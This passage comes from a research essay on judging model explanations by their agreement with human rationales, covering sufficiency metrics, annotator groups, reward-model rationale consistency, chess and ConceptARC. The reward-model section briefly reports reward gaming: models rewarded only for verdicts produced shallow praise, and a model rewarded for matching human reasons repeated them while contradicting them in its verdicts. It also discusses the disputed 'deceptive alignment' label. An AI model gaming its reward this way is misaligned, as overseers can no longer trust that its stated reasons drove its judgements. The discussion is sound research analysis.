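*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes a broader version of this problem. The study collected crowdworkers' ratings of explanations from systems on the HotpotQA leaderboard and found that automatic scores reflected these ratings poorly and can become less informative over time. It recommends ranking systems on several qualities without averaging the results into one number. Adding references to a benchmark can fix unfair penalties for unusual reasons, but a clear explanation and a confusing one may still get the same score.

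### Cost, coverage and bad rationales

The methods for finding alternatives differ in how much work they take, what they miss and how they let bad rationales through.

| Method | Work | Known gaps | How a bad rationale can get credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER: annotators search for evidence | Experts needed unlimited time for full coverage | 28% of the experts' evidence | Irrelevant sentences carry no direct penalty |
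| R4C: three people write explanations | 90 cents per question | A third reference still added 2.4 points | Similar spelling earns partial credit |
| eQASC: three people rate retrieved chains | About 30 judgements per question | No valid chain for 24% of questions | Two careless raters are enough |
| WorldTree: two teachers rate single facts | About 57 ratings per question | Automatic completeness was at most half of manual | Relevant facts may not form an argument |
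| ConRAG: someone judges answers that miss the reference | 631 judgements for 10,000 answers | Covers only the systems tested | Depends on one set of judgements |

Collecting alternatives in advance works best for short explanations. Jansen and colleagues doubt it can scale to long ones, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of facts. The teachers they worked with also found it hard to judge a fact without seeing the rest of the explanation.

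Judging only the answers that miss the reference takes much less work, because most answers either match it or fail for an obvious reason. But the judging is still necessary. On MuSiQue, only 20 of PathRAG's 41 alternative chains were valid, compared with 58 of HippoRAG 2's 63. Accepting every apparent alternative would have rewarded the system whose chains were most often wrong.

However, re-scoring requires new judgements for each new system. Researchers can add the valid answers to the references, as Thorne and colleagues did, but later systems are then scored against references that partly reflect earlier systems' answers. Judging a fresh sample of misses from every system, old and new, would make the comparison fairer.

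The original references need checking too. Bänziger and colleagues found that 312 of their 2,066 MuSiQue questions had at least one reference link that no document supported. Removing these questions raised the share of reference links that ConRAG recovered from 28.4% to 32.4%.

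## Whether agreement with human rationales shows human-like reasoning

Researchers may take high agreement with human rationales as evidence that a model reasons like people, and low agreement as evidence that it doesn't. When people have several good reasons for an answer, a model can reason as some of them do and still not match the reference rationale, so low agreement doesn't show that its reasoning is unlike theirs. High agreement doesn't show human-like reasoning either if the model's rationale is not what led it to its answer.

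### Giving models only the words that people marked

A model that relies on the same words as people should be able to answer from those words alone. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested this on six datasets: FEVER, MultiRC, e-SNLI, two collections of film reviews, and WikiAttack (Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks). They trained four types of model on the full texts: logistic regression, random forests (which combine many decision trees), LSTMs (an older kind of neural network), and the language model RoBERTa. They then deleted everything except the words people had highlighted and measured how much of its confidence each model kept.

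RoBERTa was the most accurate of the four models, but in five of the six datasets, the human highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests.

Agreement with people and faithfulness metrics can therefore favor different explanations, as they did for attention weights and LIME on ERASER's film reviews.

Sufficiency also depends on how confident a model is to begin with, so RoBERTa's lower sufficiency does not show that logistic regression reasons more like people. Suppose logistic regression gives a label 70% probability from the full text and 65% from the highlights, while RoBERTa goes from 99% to 85%. RoBERTa drops 14 points and logistic regression only 5, yet RoBERTa gives the label a higher probability from the highlights alone than logistic regression does from the full text.

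A text with most of its words missing is also unlike anything RoBERTa saw in training. When Carton and colleagues trained RoBERTa on highlights alone, it became more accurate on highlights in four of the six datasets, with a large gain on e-SNLI. Some of that gain may come from the model inferring the label from the amount of text left, since annotators marked nearly 40% of the words when the label was entailment but only 16% when it was neutral.

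Comprehensiveness gave the opposite ranking. Deleting the highlighted words lowered RoBERTa's confidence by 0.3 to 0.5 on average, depending on the dataset, and affected the two simplest models much less. RoBERTa evidently relied considerably on the words people marked, but the rest of the text could often support its label too.

Both metrics also need a baseline. On WikiAttack, RoBERTa called a comment harmless even when the input was empty, so an empty highlight could have a sufficiency of 0.971 (on a scale where 1 is best). Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing each highlight with an empty one. If $S(r)$ is the sufficiency of highlight $r$ and $S(\varnothing)$ is that of an empty highlight, the corrected score is

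$$\frac{S(r) - S(\varnothing)}{1 - S(\varnothing)}$$

An empty highlight now scores 0. A highlight with a sufficiency of 0.98 scores 0.95 if the empty highlight's sufficiency is 0.60, but only 0.33 if it is 0.97.

They also deleted random words from the highlights, a few at a time. On WikiAttack and both sets of film reviews, the shortened highlights stayed sufficient through many deletions, but comprehensiveness fell quickly as the deleted words went back into the rest of the text. This pattern is expected when several marked words could each support the label alone. One person's highlight can therefore contain several sufficient reasons, and a model that uses only one of them will have lower recall when scored against it.

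### Which people a model is compared with

A model's agreement with human rationales also depends on whose rationales they are. For *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, 744 annotators labelled texts and marked the words that justified their labels. They formed six groups of equal size, with Black, Latino and White annotators each divided into those under 36 and those over 37. One person from each group annotated each text. The texts came from CoS-E and two sentiment datasets, SST-2 and DynaSent.

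The researchers trained 16 models on each task and used two methods to find the words that most influenced each model's predictions. They compared highlights on the 522 texts for which all six groups had chosen the same label. White annotators' highlights were on average the most similar to other people's, while those of young Black annotators were less similar. On the sentiment texts, the models generally agreed more with older annotators than with younger ones of the same ethnicity, but on SST-2 they agreed more with young White annotators than with older ones.

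The average gap between a model's best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.054 in token F1, nearly a fifth of the average score of 0.29. So a researcher who took references from only one group could get a noticeably different result. But each text had only one annotator per group, so the data can't show whether people agree more within a group than across groups. Some of the apparent difference between groups could be ordinary variation between individuals.

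The average F1 of 0.29 is hard to interpret without a chance level. The models marked about as many words as people did, between 30% and 33% of a text. If two highlights each cover a share $r$ of a text at random, their expected F1 is about $r$, so random marks would also score roughly 0.3. However, the IoU was at least 0.5 in 24% of comparisons, which means an F1 of at least 0.67, so the models were not simply marking at random. The other 76% must then have averaged an F1 of 0.17 or less. The models seem to have matched people well on about a quarter of the texts and badly on the rest.

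Larger models were slightly more accurate but tended to agree less with human rationales. With one explanation method, attention rollout, the negative correlation between size and agreement was significant on all three datasets. With the other, layer-wise relevance propagation, it was significant only on DynaSent, and the correlation on CoS-E was significantly positive. Since the direction of the correlation can depend on the explanation method, this is weak evidence that larger models reason less like people. All 16 models were also BERT-type models, which predate today's chatbots, so the trend may not extend to current systems.

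### Right verdicts and unmatched reasons

A recent claim about human-like reasoning concerns reward models, which judge other models' responses for use in training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, asked 19 language models which of two responses human experts would prefer, and why. Even the best models gave only about 40% of the experts' reasons. OpenAI's o3-mini picked the preferred response about as often as the larger o3, but its reasons matched the experts' only about half as well. Wang and colleagues call this a "deceptive alignment trap".

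They used 1,000 cases from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which three evaluators comment on each pair of responses. Their method has four steps.

1. GPT-5 turns the three evaluators' comments into one list of separate points. It keeps only specific problems with the responses and drops praise, vague remarks and contradictory statements. The final lists have three to seven points, with an average of 4.37.
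2. The model under test names the better response and lists its five main reasons.
3. Another language model, Qwen3 Plus, compares the lists and scores how fully the model's reasons cover each human point, from 0 to 1. Each model reason can match only one human point, so a broad reason can't earn credit several times.
4. The researchers divide the total by the number of human points and average the results over all cases. They call this score rationale consistency.

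The score measures recall, so a good reason that nobody on the panel gave adds nothing to it and uses up one of the model's five places. If the panel's list has seven points, even a perfect model can score at most 5/7.

In one case, a user asked for adverts for something called "Tips" that tell people to play their game in advance to relieve stress, with the instruction "count limit 100". The experts preferred response B and made four points: response A left out the product name, used hashtags and exceeded 100 characters, while B failed to mention playing in advance. o3 covered three of these points, and o3-mini covered none, though it also chose B. One of o3-mini's reasons was that B described its adverts as under 100 characters.

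That is a bad reason, because a response can claim to be short without being short. But we know this from examining the reason, not from its absence from the experts' list. The experts' point about length is also debatable, because the user did not say what to count and A's four adverts total only about 65 words.

### What a person would score

Wang and colleagues did not measure how well people match each other under these rules. They tested reliability in two other ways. A second language model gave almost the same scores when it did the matching ($R^2 = 0.983$), and the models ranked similarly on a separate creative-writing dataset with different annotators (a rank correlation of 0.85). These results show that the measurement is consistent, but they don't show that a person would score much more than 0.4. They also removed the creative-writing cases on which the three annotators disagreed,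 cutting that dataset from 350 cases to 207, so it can't show the full range of human opinion.

We can roughly estimate what a person would score from two cases in the paper's appendix. The appendix gives each evaluator's comments, so we can count how many points in the combined list each person contributed. In one case, a user insists that Margaret Thatcher hypnotized a minister. The other is about the plot of the television series *Continuum*.

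| Case | Points in the combined list | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thatcher | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| *Continuum* | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The evaluators would have averaged 0.44 on the first case and 0.33 on the second, or 0.39 overall. This is close to the best models' score, even though each evaluator's comments helped create the list. Two cases are weak evidence, and the evaluators might have scored higher if asked for five reasons. But a model could score 0.4 and still reason about as much like the panel as the panel's own members do.

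Without a human score, we therefore can't conclude that even the best models fall far short of human judgement. The gap between o3 and o3-mini is more robust because both models were scored against the same lists. If the lists contain the same share of each model's good reasons, o3-mini gave about half as many good reasons as o3. The scores would exaggerate the gap if o3-mini's good reasons were ones that people rarely mention. Someone would have to judge the unmatched reasons to find out, as Bänziger and colleagues did for chains of facts.

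The training results are the most convincing because they don't require the experts' reasons to be the only good ones. Wang and colleagues trained two versions of each of two models to judge responses. They rewarded one version only for the right verdict, and the other for both the right verdict and reasons that matched the experts'. The second version did better on two other benchmarks, averaging 82.9% against 76.8% for the smaller model and 84.6% against 80.3% for the larger one. Human reasons can be useful in training even if they are incomplete, as Zaidan and colleagues had found with highlights.

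Rewarding only the verdict also made the reasons worse on a measure that does not depend on the human lists. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Rewarding reasons that matched the human lists cut this share to 0.05%, but the drop was partly a direct result of the reward, because those lists contain no praise.

The label "deceptive alignment" is stronger than the evidence supports. It usually refers to a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. Wang and colleagues use it for right verdicts with wrong reasons, and they did not test whether o3-mini intended to mislead anyone or whether the reasons it listed had led to its verdict.

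One of their experiments also shows why high agreement can mislead. When they rewarded a model only for matching human reasons, it learned to reproduce those reasons without using them to judge responses, and it gave verdicts that contradicted them.

### Three explanations of a chess position

Chess makes it easier to tell reasoning like a person from reasoning well, because computers can outplay any person. In *Three-Body Alignment*, Chua, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared explanations of chess moves from three sources: grandmasters, human commentators explaining a chess engine's suggestions, and language models. They converted each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and plotted the results. The explanations formed visibly separate groups by source.

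A language model also classified 500 explanations by source. It was right 63% of the time from the text alone and 72% when it was also given the state of the game, compared with 33% for random guessing.

Chua and colleagues take the separation as a sign of fundamentally different ways of thinking about the game. It could also come from vocabulary and style, since a grandmaster reviewing a game and a commentator interpreting a computer discuss different things. Their explanations also formed separate groups, even though both are people, so a language model's distance from the grandmasters doesn't show that its explanations are unlike a human's. The study does not report how similar two grandmasters' explanations of the same position are.

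The sources can also recommend different moves. In the paper's opening example, the grandmaster, the commentator and the language model each choose a different square for the same knight. Explanations of different moves should differ, so this comparison can't show how often the sources would give different reasons for the same move.

The researchers then tried to make Google's Gemini models explain moves more like grandmasters by showing them grandmasters' explanations of similar positions before each answer. Similarity to the grandmaster's actual explanation rose to 0.73, compared with 0.50 without examples and 0.61 with less carefully chosen examples. The models may have reasoned more like grandmasters, or they may only have picked up the wording of the examples.

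The effect on the moves was mixed. On a scale where 1 is the engine's best move, average quality rose from 0.40 without examples to 0.75 with the grandmasters' explanations. But in positions where the human-like plan and the engine's calculation diverged, the highest scores fell from 0.8 to 0.6. By the paper's formula, the loss per move rose from about half a pawn to a full pawn. If a model finds a better move for a reason no grandmaster would give, its low agreement is accurate evidence that it doesn't reason like a grandmaster, but not that it plays badly.

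### What a sound comparison needs

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a sound comparison of models with people. It used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured cells before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) wrote down their rules as well as their answers, and the researchers already had rules from people who had solved the puzzles.

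The researchers sorted rules into three main classes instead of asking whether a model's rule matched one person's. Some rules used the idea the puzzle's designers had intended, some fitted the examples in another way, and some did not fit the examples. The researchers explicitly do not call the second class incorrect. With text input, o3 solved 77% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people, but the best models used the intended idea considerably less often than people did.

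A human score is hard to compare with a model's unless both get the same input and instructions. In ConceptARC, people saw coloured pictures, while the models got their best results from grids of numbers that stood for colours. For one puzzle, Gemini wrote a rule that used the numerical order of the colours, which people could not have seen in the pictures. Some of the difference between human and model reasoning may therefore come from the input.

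Wang and colleagues could use comments they already have to get a human score to compare with the reward models' scores. They could build each list from two evaluators' comments, then score both the third evaluator and the models against it. New evaluators who each had to list five problems would make the comparison fairer.

To validate a set of rationales, judges should rate the human and model ones together without knowing which is which. The chess study suggests that removing the names may not be enough, because a language model could often identify the source from the text. Rewriting all the rationales in the same style first would help. The judges also need relevant expertise. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that technical language can make a medical explanation convincing to a layperson even when a doctor would notice flaws in its reasoning.

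Validation shows whether a reason is good, but not whether it is human-like. A chess engine's reason for a move can be excellent even if no person would have thought of it. To test human likeness, researchers also need to know how often people independently give each reason.

ERASER tests whether an explanation is faithful by deleting the words it mentions, but this test is less reliable with current language models. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model may still predict a review's sentiment after every sentiment word is gone, refuse to answer an unnatural text, or give a different answer when run again. Repeated runs would at least separate the effect of a deletion from random variation.

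Beger and colleagues instead checked whether each model's answer followed from the rule the model wrote. It did in over 90% of the cases they examined, whether the answer was right or wrong. This is good evidence that the rules were relevant, though a model could still have found its answer another way and then written a rule to fit it.

In one ConceptARC puzzle, the test grid distinguishes between two rules that both fit all the examples. The intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to remove the two smallest objects, using the colour numbers to break ties. The two rules give different answers on the test grid, so Gemini got it wrong.

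In another puzzle, the solver has to return the middle colour in a row. Claude's rule was to list the rarest colours in numerical order and return the second. This happened to give the right answer on the test grid, so someone checking only the answer would not have noticed that the rule was different. On a row with the colours 3, 7 and 5, the correct answer is 7, but Claude's rule returns 5.

The next table shows how far each study meets these conditions.

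| Study | Human score on the same task | Other valid reasons | Faithfulness test | Inputs that separate reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* | Yes, between groups | Not judged | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Only those given by three evaluators | No | No |
| Chua and colleagues | No | Not judged | No | No |
| Beger and colleagues | Partly, because people saw pictures | Separated from wrong ones | Compared rules with answers | In some puzzles |

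### Bad references and convenient excuses

Some human rationales are wrong or incomplete. Carton and colleagues give a FEVER example about the year the album *No Way Out* came out, where the annotator's highlight left out the album's title and had a sufficiency of only 0.005. In a WikiAttack comment with two insults, the annotator marked only one, and deleting it barely changed the model's confidence because the other insult was still there. A model that disagreed with either annotator could have had a better rationale than the reference.

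Researchers can't assume that every mismatch with a human rationale reflects another good reason, because then no result could count against a model. For example, they would have to excuse a classifier that recognises birds by the scenery, even though it relies on a shortcut.

Researchers can prevent this by requiring evidence for the alternative rationale. If a model prefers a response because the response claims to be under 100 characters, researchers can test the model on a response that makes the same claim but is too long. A model that still prefers that response because of the claim is using a shortcut, even if some human evaluators would have made the same mistake. If the model's reason holds up on such inputs and judges accept it, a mismatch with one person's rationale is no longer a good reason to reject it.

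This standard is demanding, and often nobody has tested a model's alternative reason. In that case, it is reasonable to be more suspicious of an unusual reason than a common one, since many people have independently found the common one relevant. But low agreement should lead to further tests rather than a final judgment.

### Whether plausibility should be a goal

Some researchers would stop scoring explanations by their agreement with people altogether. *The XAI alignment problem* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023), an earlier version of *Rethinking AI Explainability and Plausibility*, argues that an explanation should take a form people can understand but need not have the content they expect. It compares a model to an alien who should speak a human language but need not repeat a human's exact words.

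Jin and colleagues give the example of a heatmap that highlights part of a brain scan to explain why a model classifies a tumour as high-grade. If the highlighted area is where a doctor would look, the doctor can fill in the missing steps, namely that the area shows a certain feature of the tumour and that this feature indicates a high grade. If the highlighted area is somewhere else, the doctor cannot tell whether the model has made a mistake or discovered something new. Training the model to highlight the expected area would hide this problem. Jin and colleagues would instead have the explanation describe what the model found in the highlighted area.

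*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) also criticizes plausibility metrics. In its example, a program that only traces the edges of objects in an image can produce a plausible-looking explanation without using the model.

These are good arguments against using plausibility to measure faithfulness, or training a model to sound plausible whether or not it is right, but they don't show that plausibility is useless. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, keeps it as one of several desirable properties, and *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) considers it a prerequisite for understanding an explanation. That seems too strong, since people can understand a clearly described discovery even if it surprises them. But an explanation that fits what people already know is usually easier to follow.

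Plausibility also affects which explanations people choose. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) examined which of 12 qualities best predicted people's preferences between models' answers, mostly to mathematical and logical questions. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors. The researchers define plausibility as sounding right regardless of truth, so its influence on preferences is another reason to measure it separately from correctness.

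Jin and colleagues themselves accept plausibility as a way to predict whether explanations will be useful. Explanations can, for example, help people catch a model's errors. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 cases right, and its explanations are plausible in 72 of those 80 cases but in only 5 of the 20 it gets wrong. Someone who accepts only answers with plausible explanations will be right in 72 of 77 cases, or 94%. If the explanations are instead plausible for 18 of the 20 wrong answers, the same rate as for right answers, that person will be right in 72 of 90 cases, or 80%, which is no better than accepting every answer.

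Agreement scores can also help researchers find biases that a model has picked up from its training data. If faithful explanations repeatedly highlight the hospital's label on an X-ray rather than the lungs, their low agreement with doctors is a useful warning. Low agreement can't show why the model uses the label, but it can help researchers decide which of thousands of explanations to examine first.
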